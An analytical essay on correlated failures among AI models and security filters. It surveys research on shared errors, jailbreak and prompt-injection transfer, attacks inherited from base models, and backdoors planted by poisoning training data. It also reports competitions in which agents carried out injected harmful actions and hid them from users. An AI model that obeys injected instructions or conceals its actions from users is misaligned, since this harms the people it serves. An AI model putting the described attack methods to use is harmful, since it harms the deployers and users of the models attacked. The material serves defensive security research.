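Suppose two filters screen the same attacks and each misses a share *p* of them. For each attack, write down a 1 for a filter that misses it and a 0 for a filter that stops it. Each filter's record then has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance of the two records is the rate at which both filters miss, minus *p*². The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the variance, so

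P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each of two filters misses 5 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, the correlation *ρ* is 0 and 0.25 percent of attacks pass both. If *ρ* is 0.5, the rate is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.02625, or about 2.6 percent. The second filter therefore stops 95 percent of the attacks that get past the first when failures are independent, but less than half of them when *ρ* is 0.5.

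| Correlation | Attacks per 1,000 that pass both | Pass exactly one | Pass neither | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 95 | 902.5 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 26.25 | 47.5 | 926.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 100 |

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of misses, because each filter still misses 50 attacks in 1,000, but the filters miss more of the same attacks. This is bad if one filter backs up the other. If the filters protect two separate companies, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the number of attacks that hurt at least one company from 97.5 to 73.75, but about ten times as many attacks hurt both.

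A second filter can also be useless even when its misses are only moderately correlated with the first filter's. Suppose one filter misses 5 percent of attacks and a weaker one misses 20 percent, including everything the first one misses. The weaker filter then adds nothing, yet the correlation between their misses is only 0.46.

These calculations hold each system's own failure rate fixed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a system can also make decisions worse on average, even without an attacker or an unusual event. In its model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each picks the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm chooses from a list whose errors have already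 affected the first choice, whereas if they rank separately, it chooses from its own independent ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can each do best by adopting the same algorithm, whatever the other does, even though together they would hire better people if neither adopted it. Such an algorithm, more accurate than the firms' own rankings, always exists under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that picks second must do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking.

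The theorem doesn't apply directly to malware scanners, because they don't compete for malware as firms compete for candidates, but it does show that a group of buyers can end up worse off even when each chooses sensibly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. It accepts that several algorithms are informationally better than one, provided the shared algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. Security buyers often face a different choice, since a model may be popular because it is better.

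### Programs written separately

Long before language models, engineers hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students did not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million more.

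Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Every fault shared by multiple programs appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the arithmetic has limited precision.

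Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting their result. They said a NASA-led team had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, using 20 programs developed by a method close to the one their critics favored. They added that programs often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and lay in different parts of the code. If the same is true of AI models, two of them could fail on the same input without sharing an identifiable flaw.

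Diversity still improved reliability in the experiment. According to the reply, groups of three programs that voted failed at an average rate of 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for single programs. That is about 17 times better, but if the programs had failed independently at the published rates, the groups' failure rate would have been roughly 0.000001. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. If each of two versions fails once in 10,000 runs, independence predicts only one joint failure in 100 million, so checking that prediction would take a very large number of runs.

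In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the students' exercise with AI coding agents, giving the original specification to 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, when 115 such tests were expected. The most common error was to compute the circle that runs through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

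Changing the agent reduced shared failures only slightly. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least one test, 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%) failed exactly the same tests, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%). Changing the programming language did not eliminate shared failures either, even though Rust and Pascal programs look very different. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore measures how differently programs are written separately from whether they fail on the same inputs.

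Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very bad program accounts for much of that reduction, since the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures.

### Shared errors in language models

Language models give the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the agreement rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. In a third dataset,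 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

With other factors held constant, two models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement when wrong rose by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm. By the Helm estimates, two highly accurate models from different companies are more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong than two average models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that also accounts for the probabilities the models assign to each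 option.

In the most extreme case on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Cursor's Composer 2 turned out to be built on another company's model, and something similar could explain this agreement, but no public evidence confirms it.

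The 60 percent figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it can't be used as *ρ* in the formula for joint failure. A filter that labels each file "malicious" or "harmless" can miss an attack only by labeling it "harmless", so two filters that both miss an attack always agree.

The measure is more useful where one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. The overstatement was often larger for models from the same company as the grader.

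Evidence about models that share a base is thinner. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) reports substantial correlations among models that share algorithms, training data or foundation models. Li, Sarna and Lin work for Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, insurers that would have to pay if many customers' models failed at once. They trained their models on small samples and did not try to make them accurate, so their figures may not hold for finished products. For derivatives of one base model, they used a different measure, the correlation between average performance on different tasks, which does not show whether two models fail on the same input. *Picking on the Same Person* called the effect of sharing a foundation model "more complicated" than that of sharing training data.

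In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured correlated errors in forecasting by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Correlations between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research.

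The models may have seen some of the outcomes during training. To check for this, Spiro flagged the 27 percent of questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the average was 0.78, so this kind of leakage does not explain the result. However, the test would miss an answer that only one or two models had seen.

A larger difficulty is that each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick numbers around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen half the time. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each forecast is 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore does not by itself show that the models share a bias.

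### When every model fails

For three or more systems, knowing every pairwise correlation isn't enough to tell how often they all fail together. For example, three filters might face four equally common attacks. Attack A passes all three filters, while B, C and D each pass a different single filter. Every filter misses half the attacks, and every pair jointly misses a quarter, as independent filters would, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But a quarter of the attacks pass all three filters, twice the rate for independent failures. If A instead passed no filter and B, C and D each passed a different pair, the correlations would still be zero, but no attack would pass all three.

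*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures how often whole groups of models fail together. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2 percent. The pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on about 2 percent.

The likely reason is that every model fails on some of the same questions. If these make up a share *π* of all questions, and each of *m* models fails independently with probability *α* on the rest, all of them fail at a rate of *π* + (1 − *π*)*α*^*m*. Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. Suppose each filter misses 5 percent of attacks, including 2 percent that every filter of this type misses. Two such filters together let through about 2.1 percent, and ten still let through 2 percent.

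| Task in Chen's study | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 67 models | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Harder mathematics, 67 models | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming, 18 models | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice, 52 models | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, free response | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

The science results matter most for judging security from exam scores. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 multiple-choice questions, all the models failed on 10 of them. With the options, at least one model had answered each question correctly. When there are enough models and only a few options, at least one model will usually pick the right answer, perhaps by luck. Attackers don't give an AI defense a short list of options, so multiple-choice exams could understate how often a group of defenses fails together.

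These results rest on few events. The 95 percent interval for the first row of the table runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. A mistake in an answer key would also look like a failure by every model. The measured excess of joint failures also depends on the statistical method. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used an unsuitable correlation coefficient, which made joint failure look 32 times as common as predicted. With the right coefficient, the ratio was about 2.5.

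### How much agreement is too much

Most of these studies compare models with a hypothetical set of independent ones, so researchers have to decide what independence would look like. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that this decision largely determines the result. Their argument is unlikely to reflect hostility to the subject, since Garg also worked on the study of correlated errors and Raghavan on the hiring model.

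The simplest baseline uses only accuracy. If two independent models answer correctly with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they will both be right or both be wrong at a rate of *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). This assumes every question is equally hard. If some are harder than others, even unrelated models will tend to fail on the same ones.

Differences in difficulty alone can produce a strong correlation between the misses of the two filters that each miss 5 percent of attacks. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 attacks are crude and both filters catch all of them. The other 100 are well disguised, and each filter misses each of them with probability one half, independently of the other filter. On average, each filter then misses 50 attacks, or 5 percent, and both miss 25, or 2.5 percent. The correlation is (0.025 − 0.0025)/0.0475, or 0.47.

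More generally, let *θ* be the probability that a filter misses a particular attack. If both filters have the same *θ* for each attack and otherwise fail independently, the joint failure rate is the average of *θ*², which equals *p*² plus the variance of *θ*. Any variation in difficulty between attacks therefore makes the filters' failures correlated. According to Ron and colleagues, Eckhardt and Lee had already argued on theoretical grounds that separately written programs need not fail independently. Knight and Leveson's statistical test assumed that each program was equally likely to fail on every input, but they also suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others.

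Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the same two leaderboards, using more models for Hugging Face. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and then measured how much agreement these estimates left unexplained. Once they included difficulty, the excess correlation shrank greatly, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

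However, the method estimates how hard each question is from the same models it is testing. If all the models share a blind spot, the method treats the questions that expose it as hard and doesn't count the shared failures as excess correlation. A monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when the sample includes few models from outside it. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation. As they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models began to look correlated. They saw the same pattern among 40 random forests, simple prediction models of a single type, trained to predict people's incomes.

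Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For example, if one groups questions by exactly which models fail on them, each model's result is the same for every question in a group, so no correlation remains within it. An overly simple baseline has the opposite effect and makes monoculture appear everywhere. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, reporting results for several of them, and investigating any differences.

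When Jo and colleagues followed this advice, they got different results on the two leaderboards. On Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the test to work. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that did not match accuracy or subject specialization but seemed to follow developer and model family. They conclude that some monoculture exists on Hugging Face.

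The objection makes correlation weaker evidence of a shared cause, but 25 attacks in 1,000 still pass both filters in the example. Why they pass affects the remedy. If the filters miss disguised attacks at random, a third filter of the same quality would stop about half of the 25. If both filters miss those 25 because they share a base model, a third filter on that base might stop none, and the defender would need a different kind of check.

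### Average and adversarial correlation

A correlation coefficient describes an average over some set of inputs. Attackers search for one input that defeats every system in their way and then reuse it, so their inputs are not a random sample from that set.

Even the two filters with independent failures let 0.25 percent of attacks through. An attacker who can test varied attempts against private copies of both would need about 400 tries, on average, to find one that works, compared with about 38 at a correlation of 0.5. Lower correlation lengthens the search but doesn't prevent it. Once the attacker finds a working input, the filters will miss it close to 100 percent of the time until someone repairs one of them.

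A test of ordinary size also cannot show that no such input exists. Two filters that miss 5 percent each and never miss the same attack have a correlation of −0.05, which is hard to distinguish from zero. On 500 test attacks, two filters with the same miss rates but independent failures would have no joint misses 29 percent of the time. Chen's result of 0 out of 130 on multiple-choice science is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

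*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers voting on whether to approve an action, under ordinary and hostile conditions. In ordinary conditions, they jointly approved an unsafe action less than 1 percent of the time. When the simulation triggered a fault that all three shared, the rate rose to between 82 and 99.6 percent, depending on the type of fault.

When the fault lay in evidence that all the reviewers read, relabeling them as different models only reduced the rate of unsafe approvals under majority voting from 97.3 to 96.8 percent. Giving them separate sources of evidence reduced it to 6.7 percent. The simulation had these dependencies built in, so its results don't measure how often real reviewers share a fault. They do illustrate how average performance can look excellent when a fault almost never occurs by chance, even if an attacker who knows how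 to trigger it can do so every time. A prompt injection in a document that several models read could be such a fault.

High correlation on exam questions does not prove that models share a security flaw. Two models may give the same wrong answer in chemistry because the wrong option is plausible or because their training data contained the same error. A jailbreak targets a model's training to refuse certain requests, which companies can do quite differently even when their models have the same factual knowledge. Conversely, models that rarely make the same factual mistake could still follow the same injected instruction.

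The number of different attacks needed to compromise every model in a group, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used, is a better measure for security. This count covers only the attacks the researchers tried, and a single better attack would lower it. Researchers can test more directly whether an attacker could find such an attack by developing attacks on one model and then trying them on others.

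## Why an attack on one model can work on others

The third premise of the monoculture argument is that an attacker can find a shared failure without access to the target. The attacker can work on a substitute model in private and try the result on the real system only at the end. This works if the attack transfers to a separately trained target, or if the substitute is the base model the target was built from and the target inherited its weakness. Many papers call both cases transfer, but they have different causes, and the evidence for inheritance is much stronger.

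### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Researchers first noticed transfer in image classifiers, where a picture altered slightly to fool one classifier often fooled others. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* that Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that different models tend to learn similar "non-robust features." These are patterns that help predict what is in a picture but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures will both learn such a pattern because it is useful, so reversing it misleads both. If this is right, models can share a weakness because they learned from similar data, even if they share no weights.

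In 2023 Zou and colleagues found something similar in language models. They ran an automated search on open-weight models for suffixes, short strings of mostly meaningless text that work as jailbreaks when added to a request. Some of the suffixes also worked on hosted models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports a resulting increase in harmful answers of around 24 percent for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2.

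Image jailbreaks have transferred much less well. In 2024 two groups independently tried to transfer them between vision-language models, which read both images and text, and both failed. Gupta and colleagues think text jailbreaks transfer better because they change the input, which every model receives in the same form. Other attacks change a model's internal representation of the input, the list of numbers it uses to encode it, and each model has its own encoding.

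The paper proves, for a simple case, that an attack on the input can transfer fully between two networks while an attack on their internal representations transfers poorly. Suppose a network turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*) of *H* numbers and computes its output as *w* · φ(*x*), where *w* is a list of weights. A second network uses the representation *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. The matrix cancels out, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and an altered input misleads both equally. But if an attacker adds the same disturbance *δ* directly to each network's representation, the first output changes by *w* · *δ* and the second by *w* · (*Qδ*). When *Q* is a random rotation and *δ* is the most damaging disturbance of its size for the first network, the second change is on average about √(2/(π*H*)) times as large as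 the first, and half the time it goes in the opposite direction. For *H* = 4,096, a common width for language models with seven billion parameters, the second change averages about 1.2 percent of the first.

Real networks behaved much as the proof predicts. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points. Altered images fooled the other classifiers about as often as the one they were made for, or slightly less, while disturbances to one classifier's inner layers mostly had no effect on the others. Among language models, jailbreaks fed to a model as numbers rather than text also failed on other models, unless the two models' representations were closely aligned.

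Fine-tuning starts from the base model's representations and usually leaves much of their structure in place, so attacks on representations should transfer far more easily between models derived from the same base than between unrelated models. An attacker who can only send text to a system cannot use such an attack directly. Image inputs come closer to allowing one, because some vision-language models pass the image to the language component as numbers instead of words.

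Shared weights may also help text attacks transfer between vision-language models. Gupta and colleagues built attack suffixes on two of these models at a time and tested them on 14 others. The success rate on a single target ranged from 0 to 100 percent and tended to be higher when source and target contained the same language model. Sharing the image-processing component made little or no difference.

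### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

If attacks transfer because models represent inputs in similar ways, they should transfer best between the models whose representations are most similar. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), using 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families that ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. An input's strength against a model was the average score of the ten answers, and the input counted as successful if the highest score was at least 0.5.

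They measured similarity with harmless prompts only, so that the measure would not simply reflect how the models had learned to refuse. They recorded each model's internal representation of 10,000 prompts, 80 percent of the way through its layers, and listed the 100 nearest neighbors of every prompt. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbor relations they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two models agree on 67 of the 100 neighbors of a typical prompt, their similarity is 67/133, or about 0.5, and few pairs scored higher.

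Angell and colleagues then measured, for each pair of models, how well an input's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity looks sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

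This measure of transfer depends on how the attacks rank, not on how many succeed. If only 50 of the 10,329 inputs worked on the target, it would still get a perfect score as long as those 50 were the strongest on the source. The rankings could also agree because some strategies work better than others against any model. Studies of correlated errors on ordinary questions have a similar problem, because some questions are harder than others for every model.

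Their second experiment is better evidence that similarity causes transfer, because they changed the similarity and measured the effect on transfer. In each of three pairs, they fine-tuned a "student" from one family on a "teacher's" answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in some of the student's own refusals to keep its safety training intact. The similarity of Gemma-2 27B and Qwen-2.5 14B rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that the models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbors to sharing about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more successful against the teacher, both for the fixed set of inputs and for new attacks built on the student.

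An attacker could therefore make a better substitute for a hosted model by asking it only innocent questions, and the provider would see no harmful requests. The result also fits Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' finding that it takes fewer attacks to break a group of models after they all learn from the same model's outputs.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that within families, models that represented harmful prompts more similarly shared more suffix attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families the correlation was −0.34, and it was also negative for three other measures of similarity. Angell and colleagues pooled all their pairs, and 57 of the 190 possible pairs came from the same family, so family resemblance may account for part of their trend, but it cannot account for the effect of training a student on a teacher from another family. The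 two studies also used different attacks, since *AnchorRep* made this comparison only for suffixes.

Wertheizer and colleagues trained five models so that their representations of harmful prompts moved away from those of another model. Suffixes built on other models then succeeded at most 1.1 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Mistral before the training. The training also pushed the models toward refusal, which makes this weaker evidence that shared representations cause transfer. Training only to move the representations away cut attack success to nearly zero, but it also garbled the models' ordinary answers, which would itself make jailbreaks fail. The full defense did less against attacks that work through meaning. A method that rephrases requests, aimed directly at the defended Llama-3, succeeded 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent before.

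Ball and colleagues studied what makes a suffix transfer. They built 10,000 suffixes for each of four small or older models and measured how each suffix shifted the model's internal state along its "refusal direction," the difference between its average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Suffixes that pushed the state further away from refusal were more likely to work on other prompts and other models. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, also worked better on Qwen than suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama.

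### Evidence from commercial models

The same asymmetry appears on a much larger scale in commercial products. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan AI held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to make agents built on 22 models break their rules, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The organizers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten robust models usually worked on weaker ones too. Models from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, which the organizers took as a sign of shared weaknesses and a risk of correlated failures.

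*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts at prompt injection through emails, code or web pages. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models in the competition and two others.

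| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The top left figure comes from rerunning successful attacks on the same model. Similarly, when two customers use the same hosted model, an attack that works against one would not always work against the other, and may need several tries.

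Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit something more fundamental in how models follow instructions, but differences in robustness alone could also produce the asymmetry. Suppose attacks are spread evenly in strength from 0 to 100, and one model falls to every attack above 50 while another falls only to those above 90. Every attack that works on the second model will work on the first, but only a fifth of those that work on the first will work on the second, even though the models share no particular flaw. Differences in robustness can't explain why models from the same provider resemble each other, so that resemblance is better evidence of shared weaknesses.

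The figures probably overstate how well attacks transfer in practice. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to use on another, so some of the 44 Opus attacks in the table may have first been developed against other models. Participants also saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, information an outsider usually would not have.

The direction of transfer matters to an attacker choosing a substitute model. Attacks developed on Qwen, which anyone can download, failed on Opus. The attacks that worked on almost every model were developed on Opus, a hosted model whose provider can watch for suspicious use. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) reached a similar result with automated attacks. They built suffix-style injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model,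 kept cases in which the injections worked, and tried them on seven other models.

The injections succeeded 22 to 36 percent of the time on larger Qwen models, compared with 48 to 61 percent on the original model. They succeeded less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen models of different sizes cannot have the same weights, so their resemblance must come from something else they share, such as training data, training methods or distillation from one model to another.

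When Hofer and colleagues used a method that could query GPT-5 and adjust to its responses, single attempts succeeded nearly 5 percent of the time. The version designed to work across many tasks succeeded at least once in four independent runs on 30 percent of the test cases. In this experiment, a small open-weight model could not replace access to the target.

But the failure may be partly due to the kind of attack. Choosing characters at random worked about as well as choosing them from the model's internal signals, so the method was not strong even on the model it was built on. The transfer test covered only these mostly meaningless strings, while people in the competitions mostly used text that models could understand. Results on hosted models also differ between two other papers. *JailBound* (2026) reports 20.8 percent average success on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for attacks built on a Qwen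 model, while *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports high success on frontier models for attacks built on an open model.

### Weaknesses inherited from a base model

When the target is a derivative, the attacker can use its base model as a better substitute, because the target was adapted directly from it. Vision researchers have studied this case in detail. A backbone is their equivalent of a base model, a network trained on a large collection of images that others adapt to their own tasks. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 publicly available backbones, varying the task and fine-tuning method, and made about 20,000 comparisons between them.

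An attack that used only the shared backbone outperformed attacks that repeatedly queried the target, and nearly matched attacks with full access to it. Having the backbone's weights helped the attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the owner had built the classifier. All the substitutes in these comparisons came from the target's own backbone, so the study shows how much that backbone helps an attacker, but not how much worse an unrelated backbone would have worked.

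Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for language models in *One Leak Away*. They took eight open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families, using the released chat versions, which already had safety training. They fine-tuned each into five derivatives, using data for general instructions, programming or arithmetic. They then built suffixes on every base model and tried them on all the derivatives. The suffixes built on a derivative's own base worked best.

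How well the attacks worked depended on the method and on what else the attacker had. The figures below are averages over the eight base models, calculated from Tan and colleagues' results for each.

| What the attacker used | Average success on derivatives | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard suffix method, on the derivative itself | 49.8% | 30–70% |
| Standard suffix method, on the base only | 21.9% | 9–40% |
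| Tan and colleagues' method, on the base and four other derivatives | 75.9% | 63–89% |

With the standard method, an attacker who had only the base succeeded a little under half as often as one who had the derivative. The third row shows Tan and colleagues' new method for finding attacks that survive fine-tuning. It beat the standard method even when the standard method had full access to the target, but it also learned from the base's four other derivatives, so the comparison is not quite even. A real attacker would have to find or make such derivatives, which is feasible with an open-weight base.

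Knowing the right base also helped less with the new method. When Tan and colleagues built attacks on the wrong base, the success rate was lower but still often exceeded 60 percent. Attacks built on Qwen-7B even worked better on DeepSeek's derivatives than on Qwen-7B's own. The experiment supports the idea that models inherit weaknesses from their base, but attacks also often transferred between models that have no weights in common, at least when the models were small.

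Further training weakened the inherited attacks only a little. On derivatives fine-tuned for general instructions, average success fell from 75 to 67 percent after a round of training on human preferences. Compressing the weights to save memory made almost no difference, and neither did LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the base's weights unchanged. By contrast, *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes built on base models never worked on versions with LoRA additions, though those additions appear to have been a defense against such suffixes. The weakness therefore seems to survive ordinary fine-tuning, though fine-tuning aimed at it may remove it.

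Tan and colleagues also tried a defense similar to Forrest's proposal to scramble memory layouts. Before fine-tuning, the owner secretly rearranges and rescales parts of the base model in a way that leaves all its outputs unchanged. For four of the eight base models, this cut the new attack's success rate from 67–89 percent to 18–31 percent. The result is surprising given Gupta and colleagues' argument, because a text attack depends only on how a model's outputs respond to its inputs, and the rearrangement doesn't change that. The benefit must arise during fine-tuning, perhaps because the rescaled model learns along a different path. If so, the benefit could vary a good deal with how the owner trains the model.

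These experiments used small models that were already old by 2026, and they assumed that the attacker had the base model's weights and knew the target was derived from it. Both assumptions are reasonable for many derivatives on Hugging Face, where uploaders often name the base model. They would have been harder to meet for Cursor's Composer 2 before Cursor disclosed that the model was built on Kimi. A company that trains a large base model much further may also change it more than Tan and colleagues did by fine-tuning.

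### Weaknesses planted upstream

An attacker who can influence the training data might plant a weakness rather than search for one that the developers left by accident, and would then know in advance which input triggers it. Researchers call this poisoning. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only after a particular trigger. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, where anyone can publish.

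In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could teach models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data. One hundred were not enough, but 250 worked even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control some fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for large models.

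A backdoor in a base model could reach all its derivatives, but only if it survives their later training. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened it, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Producing gibberish or switching to German is much simpler than the behaviors an attacker would want most. They also planted a more dangerous backdoor, which made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. But they placed those examples in the fine-tuning data, which is usually harder for outsiders to reach than the web.

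Poisoning could also affect models that have no common ancestor. If several developers collect the same 250 poisoned web pages, each of their base models might learn the same trigger. The attacker would not need to transfer an attack from one model to another, and comparing the models' weights or developers would not reveal the shared weakness. It is not yet known whether this would work on the largest models after their developers have filtered the data.

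Weaknesses might also spread through data that look harmless. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning," in which a model picks up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them, and the student began to favor cats too. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. If security weaknesses spread in the same way, filtering the training data would not stop them, and models with a common base would be most at risk.

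Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. It appeared for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had reported, but only when the student learned through LoRA and the LoRA additions were neither too small nor too large. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. When training and testing used the same system prompt, one Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers to questions about favorite animals and similar topics, up from 9 percent before training. When testing used no system prompt, the figure was 13 percent.

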